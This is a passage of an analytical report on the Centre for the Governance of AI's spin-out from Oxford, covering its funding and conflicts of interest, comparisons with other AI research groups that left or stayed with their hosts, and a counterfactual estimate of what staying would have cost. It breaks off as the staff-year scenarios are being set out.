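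Growth has made this dependence riskier. In 2021 GovAI had about ten people in a shared building and could have survived a bad year on a few hundred thousand pounds. It now has about 60 people and offices in two expensive cities. If a donor who supplied half of the 2025 budget withdrew, GovAI would have to replace about $6m a year or cut its spending by that amount.

A funder can influence research without threatening to withdraw its money. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, sat on GovAI's advisory board from 2021 until it became a formal board in 2024. Coefficient Giving and Longview have also proposed projects for GovAI fellows who do non-research work. None of this is improper, but a university department would find it easier than GovAI would to study these foundations' faults.

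### The dispute over a co-leader from DeepMind

When GovAI announced in 2021 that Dafoe would join DeepMind while remaining a co-leader of GovAI, a commenter with the username ofer objected. Regulation of AI could affect the share price of Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, and GovAI's research agenda included the question of when and how states should take control of AI companies. The commenter argued that an employee of one of those companies therefore had a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulation.

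The commenter also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximise its share price, but later withdrew the claim. The objection doesn't depend on it, because an employee has reasons to avoid harming an employer whatever the law requires of the company.

GovAI agreed that the issue was important. It replied that its policy work had been cautious and had seldom taken sides on whether there should be more regulation. It also planned several safeguards:

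- Anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the decision. GovAI's example was a ranking of how responsibly AI companies were behaving.
- Neither industry, policy nor academia would have a majority on the board.
- Dafoe would share the leadership with others.

The policy GovAI published after the relaunch asks people with strong conflicts of interest to stay out of the decision and withhold their opinions. GovAI does not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations. The commenter wanted a permanent ban, arguing that the hope of future company money could influence what GovAI published, and suggested that unusual donations should need the whole board's approval. The published policy includes neither proposal.

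Recusal works for decisions about existing proposals, but it can't help when nobody proposes a project because a senior colleague might find it awkward, which is what the commenter meant by things GovAI "avoids doing". The policy also relies on people to recognise their own conflicts, and it doesn't require GovAI to publish recusals, so outsiders can't tell how often they happen.

The first advisory board met the promise about its membership only on a narrow reading. Its five members were Dafoe, Cotra, Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Only Dafoe worked for an AI company, but Toner and McCauley sat on the board of OpenAI, one of DeepMind's main rivals, until November 2023, so a majority of GovAI's advisers had a formal role at a leading AI developer. Overseeing a company as a director of its nonprofit parent is different from working for it. Toner and McCauley also showed that they were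 willing to challenge the company when they voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive shortly before they left, though GovAI could not have known that in 2021.

GovAI's publications give some reassurance, since Dafoe's job evidently did not keep regulation and scrutiny of AI companies off the agenda. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licences for the most capable AI models and enforcement powers for regulators. In 2024 GovAI researchers published a rubric for grading AI companies' safety frameworks, which comes close to the ranking that GovAI had used as its example of a conflict. In 2025 they criticised policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model. A sceptic could answer that licensing might suit large companies by keeping smaller ones out, and that a rubric leaves the awkward grading to somebody else.

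The original conflict has largely ended. Dafoe went from co-leader to president and chair of the advisory board, left the board in 2024, and is now one of about 26 affiliates. The current directors are Ding, McCauley, Toner and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who once worked at FHI. GovAI's descriptions of them list no current job at an AI developer.

Other links to AI companies have grown. Four of GovAI's affiliates work at Google DeepMind, its former fellows take jobs at the leading companies, and its researchers advise those companies on their safety frameworks. Refusing donations does not remove the conflict of interest for a researcher who hopes to work for the company they are studying. In November 2026 GovAI was also recruiting entrepreneurs, who could found for-profit companies and were offered a year's salary and $150,000 in seed money from partner funders. One organisation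 started by GovAI alumni already builds safety tests and training environments for leading AI developers. If GovAI supports more businesses like this, it will have an interest in the success of companies that sell to the developers it studies.

GovAI's public disclosures have been incomplete and out of date. After a reader asked about one of the donors thanked in its report on 2021, GovAI removed the name because the donor preferred to be anonymous. It confirmed only that the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry. In May 2026, eighteen months after it left EV, GovAI still had a governance page online that named EV as its sponsor and Dafoe as chair of its advisory board, so anyone using that page to check for conflicts of interest would have looked at the wrong people.

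## How other research groups fared after leaving or staying

GovAI is a single case, and it left Oxford shortly before interest in its subject surged. Comparing it with other groups helps show how much of its history was unusual. Several left hosts that are still open, so the host's collapse can't have driven them out. One of GovAI's former neighbours at Oxford stayed at the university and has since closed.

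### Incubation, expulsion and escape

A group's reason for leaving affects how well it is likely to do. In a planned incubation, the host and the group both expect the group to leave once it can run itself. In an expulsion, the host forces the group to leave. In an escape, the group chooses to leave because staying has started to damage it, and the host may not help.

An incubated group can choose when to leave. It can wait until it has a board, a tax exemption and a year's funding, and if it never gets them, it can stay or close quietly inside the host. The incubated groups that leave are therefore mostly the ones that were ready. An escaping group has to leave when conditions become intolerable, even if its finances are a mess. Expelled groups can't choose their date either, and when a host releases all its projects at once, as EV did, weak groups leave along with strong ones.

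Departures often mix these types. By Sandberg's account, GovAI's departure from Oxford was an escape, but the group had other reasons to want a nonprofit. Its exit from EV was the planned end of an incubation, probably sped up by EV's decision to release all its projects.

Knowing whether a group could have stayed on its old terms, and whether it wanted to, helps classify its case. Announcements rarely reveal what the group wanted, because a host has the same reasons to be polite about a group it is evicting as about one it is proud of.

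### Two planned departures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano. While at ARC, it described itself as a small team run by Beth Barnes and largely separate from the rest of the organization, so spinning it out was probably simple.

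METR announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave its host "in the coming months", according to *Updates*, its dated list of announcements. On 4 December it announced that it was "wrapping up" its "incubation period" and becoming a standalone nonprofit. The announcements were eleven weeks apart, about as long as EV's quickest project needed, though METR's legal work may have started earlier and finished later.

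METR had to change its name because the old one contained its host's name, and for a while it introduced itself as "formerly ARC Evals". GovAI avoided this problem because its name had never included Oxford or FHI. METR also changed its leadership within five months of leaving, when Barnes became head of research and Emma Abele took over as executive director. Running an independent organisation is a different job from running a project, and a founder who is good at research may not want to do it.

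METR has since grown very large for a group of this kind. In August 2026 it reported about $71m in new commitments over six months, roughly six times what GovAI spent in all of 2025. That autumn it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, helped probe OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and sent written testimony to the US Senate. METR lists more than 25 technical staff and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team.

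METR's funding is also broader than GovAI's. Ten months after leaving ARC, METR announced its first grant on an institutional scale, which came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. It now names more than a dozen other sources, including the Pew, Packard and Sijbrandij foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving, GovAI's main funder, isn't among them. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. A group that leaves its host therefore doesn't have to depend on one foundation, at least if its work appeals to donors beyond the field's usual funders.

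The Safe AI Forum's departure was slower and more orderly. The Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries, and it started in 2023 under the fiscal sponsorship of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), the Forum obtained its own American tax exemption before the two teams started moving its activities across. They had finished by May 2025. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity to provide continuity.

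FAR.AI says it always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and METR describes an incubation period. Both gave these accounts as they left or shortly before, when almost any separation can be presented as a planned step to independence. GovAI's claim that it planned its exit from EV is better supported, because it published the plan while it was still a sponsored project.

### Groups that outgrew their host

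Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit founded in 2018, also sponsors other groups. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, fees for new projects typically start at 14%. In return, it handles their hiring, payroll, accounting and legal compliance. By the end of 2025 it had taken on 114 staff for its projects and made 32 successful applications for British and American visas.

Projects give up some control in return for this help. According to Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025), a project may grant its sponsor "variance power", which means the sponsor legally owns the project's funds and has the final say over their use. At the end of 2024 Rethink Priorities held $6.6m for eight sponsored projects. It left that money out when it calculated what it could spend on its own general needs, as a careful sponsor should. But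 about $17.7m of its cash exceeded the limit for American deposit insurance, so a bank failure could have hurt projects that had no say in choosing the bank.

Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, started in April 2022. In a report on its first year, Epoch listed 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and one grant of $1.96m. It said its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, had been central to its success. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, later said that the sponsor's team had saved Epoch hundreds of hours of operational work.

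Epoch's exit is harder to date than METR's. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* lists Epoch among the projects it supported during 2024, and Rethink Priorities still held $1.36m for Epoch at the end of that year. An old version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, which lists grants up to January 2025, already calls Epoch an independent nonprofit. Epoch therefore spent a little under three years with its sponsor, about as long as GovAI spent with EV.

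Rethink Priorities may have been moving some of Epoch's money out by then. It made no grants to other nonprofits in 2023 but awarded $3.5m in 2024, of which $3.1m was still unpaid at the end of the year. Its accounts don't list the recipients, so any link between these grants and departing projects is a guess.

Epoch has done well financially since then, but mostly because of a single funder. The current version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists $22.7m from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost three times its largest previous grant. Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8m (96%) of the roughly $50m in donations for which Epoch gives an amount, compared with about four-fifths of GovAI's listed funding in 2022. Epoch also earns money from contracts with AI companies, governments and others, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower.

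Epoch AI has also lost co-founders. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla writes that Marius Hobbhahn left to create Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three employees to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work. Sevilla insists that Epoch isn't a company incubator and regards such departures as natural. Apollo used the same sponsor as Epoch and later left it too. A group's capacity can thus spread to new organisations without any decision by its leaders, which makes the group hard to judge by its headcount.

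The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, was more deeply embedded in its host, Rethink Priorities. It grew out of Rethink Priorities' own AI governance team, and the host's accounts for 2024 still listed AI governance among its core programmes rather than its sponsored projects. In spring 2026, IAPS's *Governance* described the institute as a sponsored project accountable to Rethink Priorities' board and reliant on its operations staff.

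IAPS planned to leave in summer 2026. Its *Finance Manager* job advertisement gave an expected budget of about $10m and a staff of around 50 by the end of the year. The core 2026 budget of its host, Rethink Priorities, was only $7.5m, excluding IAPS and the sponsored projects. FHI had outgrown its Faculty in a similar way, but IAPS and Rethink Priorities both thought they could achieve more apart, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support.

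Growth makes leaving a host both more attractive and more work. IAPS was planning to leave its host while expanding its programmes. According to another advertisement, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, IAPS wanted to double its fellowship, start at least two more programmes in the second half of 2026, and expand the team running them from four people to about ten. It was still producing policy research late in the year, but it is unclear whether the separation finished on time.

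Sharing a legal entity can also be awkward when sponsored projects have different policies. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations, whereas Epoch has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. If two such groups share a sponsor, one charity is responsible for both policies.

Arq, a foundation led by Max Reddel, spun out of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, in 2026. The centre had spent two years building an advanced AI team before its board decided to move that work into a financially and operationally independent body. In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the centre explains that a field moving at "such incredible speed" needs its own institution. The centre will keep working on AI, as well as on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions.

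The board's decision is weak evidence that Arq was forced out, because a board has to approve any spin-out, even one the team asked for. The friendly announcement is also weak evidence that the team left because it was ready to be independent. Better evidence would be whether the host paid for the transition, whether the team's grants went with it, and how many of the staff followed Reddel, but the Centre for Future Generations doesn't give these details.

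Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Future Generations both intended to keep working on AI after the separation. Rethink Priorities planned a new AI strategy team for 2026 to study questions less tied to Washington than those IAPS studies. A host that keeps working on the same subject may remain a useful partner, but it may also apply to the same funders. A departing group should find out which to expect before it leaves.

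### A group that stayed and closed

The Global Priorities Institute is the closest comparison for GovAI's decision to leave Oxford. It belonged to the same Faculty, stayed there, and closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI.

The Global Priorities Institute survived only a little longer than FHI, even though it had done well by the standards that the Faculty reportedly cared about. Its own record lists staff articles in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and several books from Oxford University Press. It also held 20 academic workshops and ran a training programme for future doctoral students in economics, who went on to universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT.

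The Institute was not obviously short of money either. At some point after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth £2.4m for its operating costs, one through the University and the other through EV. But EV decided in November 2023 to wind down, and the University, the Institute's host, had just closed its neighbour or was about to.

The Institute has not given a reason for closing, so it is unclear whether leaving would have saved it. Leaving might have helped if the Faculty or the University ended it. If its funders had lost interest, or its senior researchers wanted to do something else, a separate charity would have closed too. The Institute would probably also have lost more than GovAI by moving, because academic philosophers and economists need students and posts that count towards a career.

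The Institute left its research agendas online, along with an email list for anyone interested in future efforts to continue its mission. These are useful to individual researchers, but they don't keep a team together. A large university like Oxford is almost certain to survive, but that does little to protect a group inside it, because the university can close the group at any time.

Other groups stay with their hosts and continue their work. In 2025 Rethink Priorities was still sponsoring the Global Challenges Project, which runs workshops for students on risks from AI and biotechnology, and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which studies forecasting. These cases attract less attention than departures or closures because groups rarely announce that they are staying.

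### The cases compared

| Group and host | Who started the separation | Stated reason | What moved | How long it took | Group afterwards | Host afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, from ARC | Apparently both, as a planned incubation | End of the incubation period | The evaluations team, under a new name | 11 weeks between announcing the plan and the exit | About $71m in new commitments in 2026 | Survived |
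| Safe AI Forum, from FAR.AI | Both, as a planned incubation | Sponsorship was always temporary | The whole project | About two years from launch to independence | Independent by May 2025 | Survived |
| Epoch AI, from Rethink Priorities | Unclear | Unclear | The whole project | A little under three years with the sponsor | $22.7m grant in October 2026 | Survived |
| IAPS, from Rethink Priorities | Both | More impact apart, different operational needs | The whole institute, under its own name | Exit planned for summer 2026 | Active, expected about 50 staff by the end of 2026 | Survived |
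| Arq, from the Centre for Future Generations | The host's board | A fast-moving field needs its own institution | The advanced AI programme | Unclear | New in 2026 | Survived, still works on AI |
| GovAI, from Oxford | GovAI, after Oxford refused a dual appointment | Keeping its leader, lower overheads, room to grow | Team, programme and name | Four months to relaunch, three more years to full independence | About 60 people in November 2026 | FHI closed in 2024, the University survived |
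| Global Priorities Institute, stayed at Oxford | Nobody | None | Nothing | Never left | Closed in July 2025 | The University survived |
| Global Challenges Project, stayed with Rethink Priorities | Nobody | None | Nothing | Never left | Active in 2025 | Survived |

The table shows that a spin-out can work. Small research groups have left a host, kept their programme and then raised far more money than before. It also shows that GovAI's three years with a sponsor were not unusual, and that a group can leave a host when neither side is in trouble.

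The survival of these groups is much weaker evidence about the odds of closing after leaving a host. METR has been independent for three years, Epoch for almost two, and GovAI has been outside Oxford for five. That is about ten years combined, with no closures. But a group with a 26% chance of closing each year would still have about a 5% chance of lasting ten years (0.74^10). Even if these three groups were a fair sample with similar risks, their record would be compatible with a yearly risk of up to roughly 26%. In the decision model's starting case, leaving was worthwhile only if that risk was below 24%.

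The comparison between leavers and stayers is also weakened by differences in what the groups studied. METR, Epoch, IAPS, Arq and GovAI all work on AI, and most of them left while funding and attention for the field were growing rapidly. The Global Priorities Institute published on AI too, but it mainly did academic philosophy and economics. Its closure and METR's growth may reflect what donors wanted in 2025 more than the merits of independence.

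### Why failed spin-outs are missing

Every group in the table that left its host was still active when last heard from. This is suspicious, because new organisations often fail. The most likely explanation is survivorship bias, the error of judging a risky choice only by those who survived it.

A failed spin-out leaves few traces. Its website lapses, its staff update their CVs and its funder stops paying without announcing it. Its old host's records may not show the failure either. Rethink Priorities describes Epoch and Apollo as "previously sponsored", and the same words would be true of a project that left and collapsed a month later.

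The size of this effect depends on how much easier it is to find a survivor than a failure. Let s be the true share of spin-outs that survive, a the chance that a survivor leaves a record someone can find, and b the same chance for a failure. The share of survivors among the cases people find is then

sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

As an invented example, suppose that half of all spin-outs fail, and that 95% of survivors are easy to find but only 10% of failures are. Survivors would then make up 0.475/(0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%, of the easy-to-find cases. Someone who found three of these cases would have a 74% chance of finding three successes, compared with about 13% if failures were as easy to find as survivors.

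Groups that close inside a university are easier to find than groups that close after leaving one. Oxford's archive has a copy of FHI's final report, and the Global Priorities Institute left a full list of its publications. A tiny nonprofit that runs out of money may have no one left to write a final report. The record therefore misses a larger share of closures among groups that left, which makes leaving look safer than it is.

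### Strong groups both leave and last

A comparison of groups that left with groups that stayed would be biased even if it included every failure, because groups don't leave at random. A group with a respected leader, several donors and good administrators can leave more easily, and the same advantages would help it survive if it stayed.

Comparing the survival rates of groups that left and groups that stayed can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Of 100 groups, half are strong, with a 90% chance of lasting five years, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. Leaving doesn't change either group's chances. If 40 of the strong groups leave but only 10 of the weak ones do, 36 strong and 4 weak leavers would be expected to survive, which is 80% of those that left. Among the 50 that stayed, 9 strong and 16 weak groups would be expected to survive, which is 50%. The gap of 30 percentage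 points exists only because strong groups were more likely to leave.

Sponsors also select which groups they take on. Rethink Priorities received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects, or about 8%. Some of the other applicants presumably withdrew or found another host, but Epoch and Apollo still passed a selection that most groups did not. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how an average team would fare if it left its university.

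The opposite bias is also possible. A group escaping its host may leave because it is already in decline, with a frozen budget and half its staff gone. If it then fails, that is weak evidence that leaving was a mistake. Both biases apply to GovAI, because it was FHI's largest team and was leaving an institute that could not hire.

### Comparisons that would tell more

Better evidence would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as Rethink Priorities' 15 projects. Its accounts list eight that had money at the end of 2024. Others joined later, including Truthful AI, a research group that moved from another sponsor. Some of the rest must have left or ended before the end of 2024, unless they had spent all their money. Tracing all 15 would reveal any failures that a search for success stories misses.

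EV's projects are an even better test of the danger of moving, because EV released all of them, regardless of their strength. The sample is imperfect, since EV had originally chosen the projects and gave them at least a year to prepare. But a researcher would still learn more by checking on every project five years after its exit than by reading announcements.

Funders are probably best placed to compare how groups fared after leaving or staying. A foundation that supports many groups knows which asked for money to leave a host, which it refused, and which stopped applying. It could compare groups that had similar budgets, staff and reserves in the year before some of them left. It could also record each group's reason for leaving at the time, because a group that left to escape its host may, if it succeeds, later be described as a planned spin-out.

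## Whether the group would have been lost if it had stayed

GovAI left Oxford and survived, while FHI stayed and closed. That doesn't prove that leaving saved GovAI, because the relevant comparison is with a GovAI that stayed inside FHI after June 2021. The claim that GovAI would have been lost rests on four premises:

1. The Faculty's freeze would have applied to GovAI.
2. FHI would still have closed with GovAI inside it.
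3. GovAI would not have found another home.
4. Its members would not have rebuilt it after the closure.

"Staying" could mean several things, since GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on Dafoe's appointment. In the most realistic version, Dafoe goes to DeepMind anyway and Garfinkel runs the group as an ordinary FHI team. A similar arrangement did exist, since Garfinkel still headed FHI's own AI governance team when GovAI relaunched.

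The group would have been lost only if the last three premises all hold. Suppose someone puts an 80% chance on FHI closing anyway, a 50% chance on GovAI then finding no other home, and a 60% chance on its members then failing to rebuild it. They should give only a 24% chance to the group being lost (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6), even though they think each premise is at least as likely as not. The freeze also matters because it determines how much of the group would have been left to move or rebuild.

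### Whether the freeze would have applied

GovAI was already under the freeze when it left, but it might still have won exemptions. The Faculty sometimes granted them, and GovAI had an unusually good case because governments were starting to ask for its advice. The Faculty also let the Global Priorities Institute keep recruiting, so it didn't object to every externally funded group that worked on large questions.

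The best test of this argument is FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute. It was well regarded and well funded. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1m over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, to be paid through the University. Yet according to Ough, the freeze meant FHI could not take on new research scholars. If FHI couldn't get an exemption for such a well-funded programme, GovAI could probably have hoped for only an occasional post.

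On the other hand, GovAI was less vulnerable to a freeze than the scholars programme was. Most of its members worked elsewhere, and the Faculty couldn't have stopped a professor in Virginia from writing papers with colleagues in Oxford. The freeze would mainly have prevented GovAI from hiring staff and paying fellows, which is how it later grew.

### Whether FHI would still have closed

After the closure, FHI's staff and friends held what they called a wake in an Oxford pub. Ough reports that Toby Ord, who gave the eulogy, said the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that there were enough causes that removing one would not have saved it. Ord knew both organisations well, having worked at FHI until the end and sat on GovAI's advisory board.

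Most of the known causes of FHI's closure had nothing to do with GovAI. Bostrom's 1996 email would still have come to light, and Bankman-Fried's business would still have collapsed. The University's reported reason, that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, would have applied even more strongly if GovAI had stayed and made the institute larger.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that the group would have been lost. The Faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit that November. GovAI wrote memos for the British government, lent it staff and offered remarks at the summit. A university might hesitate to close an institute whose largest team was helping the government in these ways.

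But if GovAI had spent three years unable to replace people who left, it would have had fewer staff to lend and might not have been invited. Oxford had also opened a separate AI governance programme that September, so it could have closed FHI and still had experts for ministers to call. An 80% chance of closure seems reasonable, though someone who thinks the Faculty was open to persuasion could defend 60%.

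### Whether GovAI's exit hastened FHI's end

FHI might have lasted longer if its largest team had not left. GovAI's work became much more valuable to governments after ChatGPT appeared, but by then FHI could no longer cite it in its arguments with the University. Donors who cared about AI governance could fund GovAI directly. Cotton-Barratt, the head of the scholars programme, resigned two months after GovAI left, which might suggest that GovAI's departure led to his.

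The exit cannot have caused the freeze, which came first, but it could have given the Faculty less reason to lift the freeze or made FHI easier to close in 2023.

The spin-out is less likely to have had a large effect on FHI because few staff were involved. GovAI expected to involve five FHI people in the new organisation, and two of them, Ord and Garfinkel, still worked for FHI afterwards. Even counting Dafoe and a few others, FHI probably lost fewer than ten of its roughly 40 staff. It lost most of the rest under the freeze over the following years. Cotton-Barratt's complaint was about Bostrom's management.

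The Faculty reportedly reviewed FHI in early 2022. Its findings might settle the question, but they aren't public. GovAI's exit could plausibly have brought the closure forward by some months, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause. If it hastened the closure, the loss to FHI's other researchers should count against whatever GovAI saved. If ten people each lost six months, for example, that would be five years of work.

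### Whether GovAI could have found another home

The best evidence that GovAI could have moved comes from Oxford. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's main funder until 2016, launched the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in September 2023, seven months before FHI closed. According to the School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero, AI and critical metals* (2023), the Initiative would anticipate the risks of AI and help decision-makers develop national and international regulation. This purpose was very close to GovAI's.

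Many of the people were the same too. Robert Trager, who led GovAI's strategic modelling in 2021, co-directs the Initiative and also holds a post at GovAI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. The other co-director, Maike Osborne, did well-known research on automation and jobs in a programme that grew out of FHI. The Initiative lists Ord as a senior researcher, Garfinkel as a postdoctoral researcher, and Dafoe and Joslyn Barnhart as visiting fellows. Four of the eleven people on GovAI's 2021 team therefore have a formal connection to the Initiative.

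The Initiative also received money from FHI's main funder, Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4.25m over four years, which Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025 for a programme on technical AI governance. Oxford was evidently willing to accept Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance work, at least in a different part of the University.

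There were precedents for moving research within Oxford. According to Sandberg, the work on jobs continued at another Oxford Martin programme, and FHI handed its research on risk in the insurance industry to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. But these were lines of research, which are easier to move than an established team with its own staff, name and fellowships. FHI's leaders never managed to move the whole institute.

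The Initiative's existence also doesn't show that GovAI could have moved in 2021. The Initiative opened more than two years later, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and GovAI's departure may have contributed to its opening. Trager had been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and working with GovAI may have helped bring him to Oxford. If GovAI had been shrinking inside FHI, the Initiative might have opened later or with different leaders.

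The Initiative would not have suited all of GovAI either. It lists about ten people with staff titles, and more than 40 students, visitors, advisers and affiliates. The 2025 grant provides about $1.4m a year, roughly a third of what GovAI spent in 2023, and pays for postgraduates, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. The Initiative does train people, and the Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* describes it as a "unique training hub" for graduates who want careers in government, industry and civil society. But university rules on pay and appointments would still have applied, and GovAI would have found it much harder to hire someone with no academic background or open an office in Washington.

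The Initiative has nevertheless lasted. In 2026 it held a meeting in New Delhi before India's AI summit, and researchers at the Oxford Martin School warned Parliament that Britain could not count on access to the most advanced AI systems. Oxford could clearly host this kind of work, so the work did not have to leave the University to survive. It is much less certain that Oxford would have taken GovAI's whole team.

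GovAI would have had fewer options outside Oxford if it had waited. EV stopped taking on projects at about the time the Faculty announced that it would not renew FHI's contracts, so it would have turned GovAI away if GovAI had started looking for a sponsor only then. Rethink Priorities still sponsored projects, but it accepted few applicants.

FHI also had its own charity, which OpenCharities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* lists as registered on 23 November 2020, around the start of the freeze. The foundation existed partly to support FHI but could also fund other educational projects. According to the Charity Commission's *FUTURE OF HUMANITY FOUNDATION*, its income was only £270,351 in the year to March 2022, and it later fell more than a year behind with its reporting. It could have given GovAI a legal home sooner than a new charity, but it would have needed far more money and staff.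 The foundation's former chief executive, Georg Arndt, later became GovAI's chief of staff.

The estimate that the group had a 50% chance of finding a suitable home is little better than a guess, because the Oxford programme came late and the main sponsor stopped taking projects. The group's chances would have been much better if it had started looking in 2022 than if it had waited until its contracts were about to end.

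### What happened to FHI's other teams

FHI's other teams are the closest comparison for what might have happened to GovAI if it had stayed. They shared its director and Faculty, and in some cases its grant. Good Ventures says the largest parts of Open Philanthropy's 2018 award were for the scholars programme and for recruiting and keeping people in biosecurity and AI governance. Differences in funding therefore don't easily explain why GovAI became an organisation and the scholars programme and biosecurity team did not.

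| FHI team or programme | What happened at FHI | Where people went | Whether it continued as a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Left in 2021 | GovAI | Yes |
| Biosecurity | Worked on COVID-19, then lost people under the freeze | Largely unclear | No known successor |
| Technical AI safety | Researchers came and went from 2011 | A start-up, AI companies and other research groups | No |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could have moral status) | Began in FHI's last years under Robert Long | Unclear | Unclear |
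| Macrostrategy (how present actions affect humanity's long-term future) | A few senior researchers stayed until late in FHI's life | Several separate institutions | No |
| Research Scholars Programme | Could not recruit after the freeze, and its head resigned | Widely scattered | No |
| Doctoral scholarships | Supported students across the University from 2018 | Unclear | Never a single team |

The senior researchers, who are the easiest to trace, went to different places. Ough reports that Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI, Ord joined the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. GovAI lists Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, as an affiliate and says he now works at RAND Europe. All four still do related research, but they no longer share an office, a budget or a director.

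The technical safety researchers had begun moving to other organisations long before the closure. Jan Leike, for example, spent time at FHI, helped create a method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ough also credits Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others with starting a project at FHI that became the research group AI Impacts. Moves like these happen at any successful institute, so it would be wrong to blame the freeze for all of them.

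Biosecurity is a useful comparison because public interest in it also rose suddenly, as it did for AI governance. During the pandemic, FHI's researchers studied which government measures slowed the virus, and their paper became one of the most cited in the history of the journal *Science*. Sandberg and Ough both praise the team's work, but neither names an organisation that grew out of it. Public interest in the team's subject was apparently not enough to keep the team together. However, its members may have preferred other jobs, and neither history tries to follow everyone.

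The scholars programme is the clearest loss. Open Philanthropy lists two grants for it, totalling $4.7m. Scholars stayed for only two years, so the programme could run for at most another two years once recruitment stopped. GovAI's fellowship, which was still small in 2021, would have been just as vulnerable.

Doctoral students were better protected. Open Philanthropy gave $939,263 for new doctoral places, and the students were taking degrees in law, medicine, computer science and other subjects across Oxford. When FHI closed, they could presumably finish in their own departments, though they lost the colleagues who had drawn them to the institute.

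Sandberg reports that FHI lost its lead researchers and many of its most promising junior ones because of the freeze, and that this "severely reduced the Institute". He says the departures also built an "impressive alumni network and ecosystem of new nonprofits", but that many of FHI's successors have different goals or don't resemble it.

Dispersal differs from destruction because the team's members keep their knowledge and can use it elsewhere, though they lose the habit of working together and the programme that trained new people. A director who wants to keep the team together will see this mostly as a loss. A funder who cares about the subject may lose much less, and could even gain if a researcher takes useful ideas to a government or company that would not have read FHI's papers.

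### Whether its members would have rebuilt GovAI

No other FHI team is known to have closed with the institute and then re-formed under the same leaders. Sandberg quotes an FHI member who says there is "no cookie-cutter template" for copying the institute, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

GovAI would have had a better chance of re-forming than most groups. Its funder was still interested, interest in its subject was growing quickly, and most of its members already worked without sharing an employer. In early 2024 a former GovAI director could have approached Open Philanthropy with a strong case for a new organisation. But by then the best people would have had many other offers. GovAI lost Lennart Heim, its expert on computing power, to RAND even while it was thriving. If GovAI had closed, its researchers could have gone to the Oxford Martin Initiative,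 the British government's new AI institute or an AI company, all of which could have paid them sooner than a charity that still had to be set up.

Anyone refounding GovAI would also have had to rebuild its reputation and fellowship. FHI's record suggests that they would have failed, but the demand for AI governance would have made success more likely, so a 40% chance of rebuilding seems defensible.

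### Four alternatives in staff-years

The size of the loss matters as well as its likelihood. One way to estimate that size is in staff-years, where one staff-year is one person working in the group for a year.

GovAI had a team of 11 in October 2021, about 20 full-time staff at the end of 2023, 30 a year later and 40 at the end of 2025. If it grew steadily between those dates, its staff did about 91 staff-years of work from 2022 to 2025. The estimate for 2024 is 25 staff-years, which matches the 25 people GovAI reported that May. The estimate is a little too high for the early years because some of the 2021 team worked part-time.

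Each alternative below starts with the same 11 people and a freeze under which nobody who leaves is replaced. The assumed departure rate is a quarter of the remaining staff each year, which is between the 18% a year that GovAI lost from its 2021 team and the roughly 38% implied by FHI's extension of about 30% of its short contracts.

- **GovAI shrinks and closes.** The freeze continues until FHI closes in April 2024, and nobody refounds the group.
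- **GovAI moves within Oxford.** It shrinks until September 2023, joins the new Initiative, and then adds five people a year, half as many as it really added in 2024 and 2025.
- **GovAI disperses and its members refound it.** It closes with FHI, restarts in October 2024 with eight people, and then adds ten a year.
- **The Faculty relents.** It lifts the freeze at the start of 2023, FHI stays open, and GovAI adds five people a year.

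The chances in the table are calculated from the three used earlier. For example, the chance that GovAI moves within Oxford is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That case represents any other home GovAI might have found.

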